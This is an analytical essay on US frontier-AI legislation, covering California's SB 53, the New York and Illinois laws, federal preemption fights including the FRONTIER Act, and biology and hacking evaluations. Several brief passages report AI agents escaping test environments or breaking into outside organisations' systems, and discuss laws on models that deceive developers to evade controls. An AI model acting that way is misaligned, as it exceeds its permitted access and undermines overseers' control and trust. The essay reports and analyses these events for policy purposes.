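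The largest change is in who decides whether a model is too dangerous. Under SB 1047, a developer had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court. SB 53 has no such standard. A large developer sets its own danger thresholds and safeguards, publishes them, and pays a penalty if it does not follow them. It could therefore comply fully with the law by following a weak framework. The penalty is also small, at less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the full requirements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described SB 53 as a "weaker sequel".

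Some on Wiener's side had not moved to the new argument. In a September letter, Encode (2025) and its allies still compared AI with social media, saying that policymakers fifteen years earlier had failed to see what was coming. But in their main letter to the committee, the sponsors wrote that SB 53 "aims to address and gather more evidence about" catastrophic risks.

### Why a doubter might want disclosure

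A legislator who doubts the danger can still see value in gathering evidence about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious, with an expected loss of $100 million a year, and a 90 percent chance that it is negligible. Strict rules would prevent the whole loss but cost $20 million a year. She should vote against them, because on her estimate they would save only an expected $10 million a year.

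If disclosure would reveal which case was true, she could impose the strict rules only if they were needed. The expected cost would then be $2 million a year (10 percent of $20 million), instead of an expected loss of $10 million. So a disclosure law is worth up to $8 million a year to someone who would have voted against SB 1047. If the reports revealed a serious danger only half the time it existed, the law would be worth $4 million a year.

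Disclosure would be worthless to someone certain that the danger was imaginary, or if legislators would ignore what they learned. SB 53 is therefore a better reply to Lofgren, who had complained of missing evidence and welcomed public reporting, than to people who call catastrophe science fiction. The case for disclosure also assumes that evidence would arrive before the harm and that the reports would look different if the danger were serious.

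### What the amendments took out

Wiener weakened that last assumption to get the bill passed. The July draft would have required developers to report the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and any loss of control that damaged property. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, the September text drops the threshold reports and limits loss-of-control reports to cases of death or bodily injury. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

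Other changes reduced what the public would learn. Companies no longer have to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. Instead, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Contractors, including outside testers, lost their whistleblower protection. The changes also removed outside audits, which were to begin in 2030, and a duty to say whether the company could shut its models down. That duty was already much weaker than the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

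The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. The July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Trade groups reasonably objected that ordinary software can assist in one too. The final wording covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably not cover an attack on a power grid in which a gang directed the model step by step.

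These concessions made SB 53 easier for doubters to accept but less likely to change their minds. Deaths and injuries are rare, so several years without a reportable incident would provide little more evidence about the risk than the clean record that opponents of SB 1047 relied on. Near misses would provide much more, and Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that reporting systems in other fields collect them.

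### Who still called the harms hypothetical

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was one of the eight groups behind the 2024 letter that called SB 1047's harms entirely theoretical, according to its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In July 2025 it made a similar objection to SB 53, telling the privacy committee that the bill captured "a wide array of hypothetical scenarios" and would divert companies from "actual, demonstrable harms".

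Its letter was better suited to a different kind of bill. The group objected to planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario", but SB 53 dealt only with catastrophic risks and let each company decide how to manage them. The letter also attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July text of SB 53. But the letter was right that the bill gave no clear technical criteria for models evading human control, and a company cannot easily test for that behaviour without them.

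CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, changed its argument more. In 2024 it had publicised Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". The computer industry association CCIA had published a letter calling the weapons risks speculative. In 2025 the two groups and the trade association TechNet jointly criticised SB 53 for leaving out small developers whose models "pose risks of catastrophic harm". By September they were warning of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

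They had some support from Bommasani and colleagues, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size and given DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with an influential model. But the remedy would be to regulate more companies, including the start-ups that the industry had spent 2024 trying to protect. The groups also wanted lighter penalties, fewer disclosures and more time to correct violations, as they had before. Their new argument may have been sincere, or they may have chosen it as the one most likely to persuade a governor who had made the same point in his veto.

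| | Main objections to SB 53 in 2025 | Called the harms hypothetical? |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Vague definitions, heavy paperwork, disclosure of business secrets | Yes |
| CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet | Small developers left out; security of disclosed information; penalties | No, though they asked for a focus on "actual risks and harms" |
| Business Software Alliance | Should target high-risk uses; immature auditing; one national law preferable | No |
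| Consumer Technology Association | A federal matter; patchwork of state laws; audits | No |

The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the most careful case for regulating how AI is used. It noted that the same model may help run critical infrastructure or write a recipe, and that a large company has security staff while a person at home does not. It also warned that published safety plans could give bad actors a roadmap. This is a fair concern about disclosure, but it involves real rather than hypothetical attackers. The bill let companies redact details for security reasons.

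The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom for another veto, arguing mainly that Washington should handle a technology of such national importance. SB 53 partly met that objection. It overrides local rules on frontier models within California and lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as equivalent if they are at least as strict. These provisions do little for a company that faces different laws in other states.

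The Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 was surprising given his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, and its fullest duties reach even fewer companies because of the revenue test. It takes no more account of how people use a model than SB 1047 did. But its duties were lighter, and it had the support of an expert group that he had chosen himself. His objections to the scope of SB 1047 therefore seem to have mattered less than its ban, audits and penalties. SB 53's supporters had avoided the argument over whether the evidence justified those measures, and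 addressed only whether it justified asking companies for information.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. While Governor Kathy Hochul was considering it, the California privacy committee compared it with SB 53 and found that the two bills defined the risks in similar ways. Both required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. But New York's fines were much larger, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and developers had only 72 hours to report an incident.

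The Consumer Technology Association complained that the New York bill threatened open-source models, imposed unworkable requirements and relied on outside audits. It did not dispute the danger there either. New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill after it passes, so opponents had another chance to soften it (MultiState, 2025).

The resulting law is much closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, a tenth of the earlier maximum, but the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline remains. That deadline is useful when an incident is still unfolding, though a report written after three days will contain more guesses than one written after fifteen. New York has also opened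 a register of large developers, a small step that should make missing reports easier to notice because the regulator will know which companies the law covers.

Illinois's SB 315 restored part of what California had removed by requiring outside audits, which will take place every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, the Business Software Alliance had argued that auditors lacked agreed standards and that opening a model to them could expose trade secrets. The privacy committee answered that a market for auditors would not develop unless a law created demand, and California's proposed 2030 start date would have allowed more time for that than Illinois does. Audits matter to the argument about evidence because without them a disclosure law relies on companies to describe themselves accurately. But under California's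 abandoned version, auditors would mainly have checked whether a developer had followed its own plan, so a good result would not have shown that the plan was adequate.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no count of incidents reported under it has yet been made public. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. The Office is due to send the governor and the legislature its first anonymised summary in January 2027, and the attorney general is due to produce a separate summary of whistleblower reports. Members of Congress who argued about AI disasters in autumn 2026 therefore lacked the official evidence that SB 53 was supposed to produce.

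The summary may also leave out the year's best-known incident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. No death or injury was reported, so the break-in would not count as a loss of control under the final text. It might count as deception, but only if the agent had misled OpenAI itself and met the law's other conditions. The July 2025 draft would have been more likely to cover it, because it included damage to property and defined property to include intangible things. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for stricter duties during training and testing to address part of this gap.

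Published frameworks are easier to find but harder to attribute to the law. Anthropic and several competitors had them before the law, and a developer can meet the transparency requirement with the system card, or technical report, that it would have published anyway. The law's effect would be clearest at a company that had published nothing before, or one that kept an expensive promise it would otherwise have dropped.

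Such promises are difficult to check from outside. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 prohibits companies from making false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. To disprove good faith, an investigator would need the company's internal test results, which the law does not require it to publish in full.

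## The fight over federal preemption: present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates as allies

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, threatened state action on both present harms and catastrophic risk. By spring 2025 state legislatures had acted on deepfakes, cloned voices and biased algorithms, and some were considering bills on catastrophic risk. Congress had passed very little on either. Advocates who had accused each other in 2023 of worrying about the wrong dangers now shared an interest in defending the states' power to regulate AI.

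### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on that paper criticized the letter for focusing on imaginary future minds and leaving out what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

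Besides disputing the evidence, the critics wanted to keep attention on the companies that build AI. Warnings that AI itself might destroy humanity can shift blame to the software and let the company that built it present itself as a concerned outsider. The critics also had reason to resent who was getting a hearing. Gebru had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over that same paper (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned), whereas the heads of the largest AI companies signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and met senators and presidents. Hanna, who later complained that California's lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk, worked at the institute Gebru founded.

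Safety groups complained instead that laws on present harms covered too little. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. The audit would not show whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen, and a developer with no hiring product would have nothing to audit.

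That describes the law fairly but is a poor objection to it, since a law on pathogens would not help a rejected job applicant either. The two kinds of law mostly address different harms, and they do not conflict. The survey experiments on distraction later found little sign that worrying about one danger makes people neglect the other, so much of the quarrel was about trust and attention rather than what the laws should say.

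### Common sponsors in California

SB 1047 brought some of these people together a year later. Of its three co-sponsors, only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund came from a group set up to deal with catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur founded the second, Encode, as a teenager in 2020 to fight a present harm, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Its own reason to like the bill was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have created for researchers and start-ups that could not afford the large companies' prices.

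SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also asked Newsom to sign. Its members struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over the studios' use of AI. In the same legislative session, the union backed bills on digital copies of performers, which Newsom did sign. A union that had just fought employers over their use of AI had good reason to want AI companies held accountable, even though actors have no special interest in power grids or pathogens.

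This cooperation required little of the participants. A union can support a second bill by writing a letter, and nobody had asked it to give up anything for SB 1047. An alliance faces a harder test when one partner could get what it wants by dropping the other.

### Ten years without state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the tax and spending bill that President Trump wanted. It would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and criminal penalties. It included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had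 voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was there.

Supporters of preemption pointed to a real problem. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and a small developer can't afford lawyers in every state. Supporters also argued that conflicting rules would help China. But conflicting state laws are a reason to set one national rule, and the House provision would have blocked state laws without setting one.

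The moratorium's opponents had little in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties listed what their states would lose, including laws on explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material and software that sets rents. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the federal government taking power from the states. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worried about chatbots. Musicians feared losing Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a person's voice from AI imitation. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted states to remain free to pass laws on frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year moratorium too blunt an instrument for a technology changing so fast. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked it as a gift to the technology companies.

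The moratorium would have made two state bills on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, unenforceable until 2035 even if they became law. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June, while the Senate was still debating the moratorium. California had not yet passed SB 53.

### Blackburn's bargain

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, because the rules for budget bills exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had asked about country music at the 2023 hearing, remained opposed. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

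The people the exception was meant to satisfy objected to its limit on disproportionate burdens. A company could have argued in court that almost any effective rule was such a burden, and children's advocates and musicians would have had to defend their laws one by one. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the text could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to delete it. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

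The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because its supporters expected to lose once Blackburn had changed sides, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote also doesn't measure how many senators feared an AI catastrophe, since the reasons Blackburn gave were about children, artists and political bias. Catastrophic-risk groups campaigned against the moratorium, but arguments about present harms had the most influence in the Senate.

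Blackburn's abandoned bargain with Cruz is better evidence about the alliance than the final vote. It offered exceptions for children and for singers' likenesses, but nothing for people worried about biological weapons or loss of control. Had those exceptions been better drafted, Cruz might have kept Blackburn's vote, and frontier AI laws would have been preempted with hardly any senator defending them.

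### Why a single threat was enough

Groups that disagree about which AI harms are worse can still unite against a moratorium on all state AI laws, because a single vote would decide the fate of the laws each group cares about. Suppose a civil-rights group values the states' AI discrimination laws at 10 and their frontier AI laws at 1, and a safety group values them the other way round. Under the moratorium, each group would lose 11.

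If Congress blocks only frontier AI laws, the civil-rights group loses 1 and the safety group loses 10. The civil-rights group, with three staff and a dozen other bills to watch, could sensibly stay out of the fight. If Congress also offers the safety group a federal law worth 12, that group comes out 2 ahead and may change sides. The numbers are invented, but the example describes fairly well how later drafters of preemption tried to block fewer laws and offer something in return.

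The two camps also had a less calculating reason to ally. Both thought that Congress was slow and the companies were powerful, so both needed the states as a place where a bill could pass. They could agree on this while still disagreeing about whether the next disaster would be a discriminatory algorithm or a pandemic.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

Republicans tried again within months. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that they were offering colleagues language to stop states enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

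A draft executive order leaked the same month described California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The order Trump signed on 11 December left that passage out and gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example of a bad state law, saying the ban might force AI models to produce false results. Whoever edited the order judged that attacking anti-discrimination law would be more useful than attacking SB 53, though the omission doesn't show that the White House had come to believe in the danger.

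Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave child-safety laws alone. Parents had been among the moratorium's most effective opponents, and the exemption would have removed their main reason to fight another moratorium.

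The White House's framework for that bill followed in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Mensch and others had argued that the law should cover uses of AI rather than models. The framework used the same distinction to separate what states could regulate from what only Congress could. This division almost exactly matched the one between the two camps, because laws on hiring tools and deepfakes mostly govern uses, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act govern development and very little else.

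### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The first serious offer to the catastrophic-risk side came from the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. On 4 June 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

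News reports have sometimes confused this draft with the FRONTIER Act, a later stage of the same negotiation. The June draft was never introduced as a bill and covered more than safety, including school curriculums, labour statistics and research computing. The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate and shorter bill, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Jay Obernolte's office, says they developed it as part of the broader framework. In effect, they turned the draft's part on frontier models into its own bill and rewrote the preemption clause.

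| | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, outside assessments twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers to disclose, submit to audits or report incidents, where these concern catastrophic risk | No end date | Much the same, with the closest checks on the very largest developers, and a power to halt a model |

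The June draft copied much of its safety section from SB 53, including the harm thresholds. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a paper from Lori Trahan's office, explained that the draft would leave the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. The paper listed two other California laws that the draft would override rather than federalize: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, the law on detecting AI-generated content that the legislature had passed alongside SB 1047.

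Under the draft, artists and consumer groups would lose laws they valued in exchange for federal rules on a danger that was not their priority. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats were hostile within hours.

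Safety groups did not accept the offer either. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but objected that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. The Alliance, a catastrophic-risk group, rejected a catastrophic-risk bill partly to protect laws that other advocates had sought, which is better evidence of a working alliance than a joint letter.

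NetChoice, which had published the 2024 letter calling the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", broadly supported the draft and did not dispute the danger in the remarks Roll Call quotes. It wanted changes to what it called an aggressive auditing regime and to data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets.

### Bullock's case for a narrower trade

Bullock, who studies AI law and describes himself as a safety person, thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He wants a federal law because states can enforce only what their statutes say. Elon Musk's xAI satisfies SB 53 with a bare framework written in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois will require audits, but developers will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be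 lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards for frameworks and revoke a lax auditor's licence.

Bullock admits that this has a weakness, because the Commerce Department would run the regime and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A state law with a modest penalty may do more than a federal one that nobody enforces. Bullock answers that an agency takes years to build expertise, so Congress should start before it needs that expertise.

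He objected to the words "specifically regulating", which appear in no earlier preemption law, so nobody could be sure how a court would read them. A court might well have struck down a state law that made developers of general models test them for racial bias before release, because the draft defined development to include evaluating a model against safety thresholds before deployment. Bullock proposed that Congress override state laws on catastrophic risk only where it replaced them with federal equivalents. He predicted that most of the safety community and several other groups, including child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or stop opposing it.

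### What the July text changed

The FRONTIER Act moved a long way towards that trade. The bill text published by Lori Trahan's office (2026) limits preemption to disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, each only as it relates to catastrophic risk. It expressly preserves state laws on children, businesses' use of AI, and states' own purchases. The bias-testing law in the example and California's rule on training data would probably survive, since neither is about catastrophe. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the preemption is meant to cover.

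But the July text made the bill's preemption permanent, whereas the June draft had limited it to three years. In September, Roll Call was still incorrectly reporting the three-year limit. The July text restored most of what present-harm advocates would have lost under the June draft, but it would permanently end the states' frontier AI laws, which the June draft would only have suspended.

The list of subjects, which includes disclosures, audits and incident reports, also omits bans on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would let California pass such a ban but not ask a developer for a summary of its test results. A court might still find that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and the drafters probably did not want to leave states only the harshest option.

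In return, the bill goes further than SB 53. At least every six months, an outside assessor would have to judge whether each of the largest developers was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This requirement would apply to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

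Developers would also benefit from that power, because the bill makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. In June the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this amounted to ordering the model off the market. Having seen this, other developers may prefer a procedure with a hearing and a judge.

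The bill defines "acceptable" awkwardly: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An assessor would face the same forecasting problem as developers under SB 1047, and would also have to weigh the result against benefits such as faster drug research. The bill doesn't specify how to make that comparison.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies would make that comparison first, when deciding whether to release a model, and would have every incentive to find in their own favour. It also objects that state laws would lose their force at once, while the market of licensed assessors would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the licensing rules, and Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, might never happen. ARI also criticises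 the bill for giving whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

The sponsors thought events had made the danger less hypothetical. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the bill by citing a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. But the bill did not advance that summer. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill's progress, listed no action beyond its referral to two committees.

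### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute, whose letter set off the 2023 quarrel, held the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) had announced that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, would appear with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

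The organisers had broadened their case since 2023. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the Institute had issued 33 principles in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that people should keep their liberty. The declaration also calls for avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Gebru and her co-authors had accused the pause letter of neglecting concerns close to those last two. A critic from 2023 would have found much more to agree with in the declaration, whether the Institute had been persuaded or had merely learned what attracts allies.

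Sanders said that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he also asked for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He treated the present harm and the distant one as parts of a single complaint about who controls the technology. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie". Bannon agreed about the companies' power, saying Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

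They disagreed about nearly everything a government would have to do next. Sanders wanted to negotiate with Beijing, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. These positions conflict because a treaty needs China's cooperation, and trying to isolate its AI industry would make that much harder to get. Sanders was also preparing a bill, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long and that the president should act alone.

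At the same event, Trahan said her bill should "just be the start" and would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies. Roll Call noted that preemption had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium, opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak. The Assembly's speakers could unite behind a general call for stronger safeguards, but Trahan's bill required them to say which state laws they would give up in exchange for a federal one.

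### The remaining conflict

The FRONTIER Act's preemption makes no exception for stricter state laws on the subjects it covers. Adding one would directly address Carson's complaint about a ceiling. California could keep requiring more of developers, and a weak or idle Commerce Department would do less damage because states could still enforce their own rules.

Such an exception would also deny supporters of preemption much of what they wanted. Obernolte's office had promoted the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. If stronger state laws survived, developers would still have to comply with rules in California, New York and Illinois as well as federal law. Supporters of preemption would then have less reason to accept audits and emergency orders, and a bill that pleased every safety group could lose the Republican votes it needs to pass.

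Both sides of the alliance have gained from the fight so far. Catastrophic-risk groups gained more from the defeat of the moratorium, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law only after parents, musicians and governors had helped to stop the moratorium. Present-harm groups kept their own laws and gained a well-organised partner, but they spent time on a defence that won them no new protections.

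The allies' interests would still diverge if Congress offered a strong federal law on catastrophic risk and overrode only the matching state laws. A safety group would have good reason to accept. A civil-rights group would lose almost nothing directly, but it might fear that the first successful preemption would make it easier to pass a second bill preempting laws like Colorado's. Safety groups could reduce that fear by promising to oppose the second bill, but they would be making the promise after getting what they wanted, when they no longer needed the civil-rights group's help.

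## Test results and incidents as evidence for lawmakers

How much a safety group should give up for a federal law on catastrophic risk depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. By December 2026 lawmakers had far more evidence about that than in 2023. Researchers had tested whether AI helped novices in a real biology laboratory, and AI agents had broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks.

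### Amodei's forecast and the laboratory

Dario Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that AI might supply the missing knowledge for a biological weapon by 2025 or 2026. OpenAI published more reassuring results in January 2024. It asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work out how someone might create a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

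OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Gary Marcus objected that the company's correction for multiple comparisons was too strict and hid a real effect. The study also tested only written answers, which may not show whether someone could do the work.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and with filters to block help with weapons. It had ruled out this kind of danger for its earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. In a small trial, people using Opus 4 had written plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of people using only the internet. OpenAI took similar precautions in July for its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

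That same summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The virus they used is not known to cause disease. About half the participants could use only the internet. The rest could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off.

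Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants with AI got useful instructions for routine procedures, but the models often gave them wrong answers on tasks that required analysing DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Amodei's forecast was more accurate about knowledge than about what people could do with it. Scale Labs describes a study in which novices with AI did better than trained experts on several computer-based tests of biosecurity tasks. But Amodei assumed that missing knowledge was the main obstacle to an attack, and the laboratory trial suggests that this was not true for novices in mid-2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and can tell when a model is wrong. William Saunders's warning to the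 Senate in 2024 was about AI helping experts.

### How precaution and a null result can both be right

The trial did not show that AI makes no difference, because it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of success, a trial like this would have found a significant result only about 36 percent of the time.

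The participants with AI also got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

A developer can decide whether to install safeguards without proving that its model is dangerous. Suppose that novices' biological attacks would cause an expected yearly loss of *B* without AI, and that AI multiplies this loss by *r*. Safeguards that cost *C* a year and remove a share *s* of the increase are worth having if *s*(*r* − 1)*B* exceeds *C*.

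If the safeguards cost $10 million and remove half of the increase, then with a *B* of $100 million they pay for themselves when *r* is above 1.2. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is above that, so a developer would be right to install them even though the trial could not exclude an *r* of 1. If *B* is only $10 million, *r* would have to be above 3, which the trial makes unlikely, so the safeguards would probably be a waste of money. These amounts are invented, and success at one laboratory task is only a rough guide to success in an attack.

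Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide before the results existed. In 2025 neither presented its caution as proof of danger, which would have been wrong. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite the trial against claims that AI had already made weapons easy for anyone to build. But the trial doesn't support the claim that there is no risk, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. They left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their test was easier than a real attack. But the models they tested are now more than a year old.

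The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. To guard against bias, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and another from the same month, calls the two trials the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory with measurement in this field.

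### Tests of hacking ability

Evidence on hacking has accumulated faster than on biology, partly because researchers can test the whole task on a computer. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

Many people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who said that announcing a powerful model outsiders could not evaluate "smells overhyped". The complaint was reasonable, because Anthropic had chosen both the examples and the conditions.

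In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates the ability to find a software flaw from the ability to exploit it. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of three to thirteen months. Some sceptics saw no such jump because they looked at results for an early version of the model, or at tests on which several models already scored near the maximum.

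The evidence on finding software flaws was weaker. Twenty-one organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

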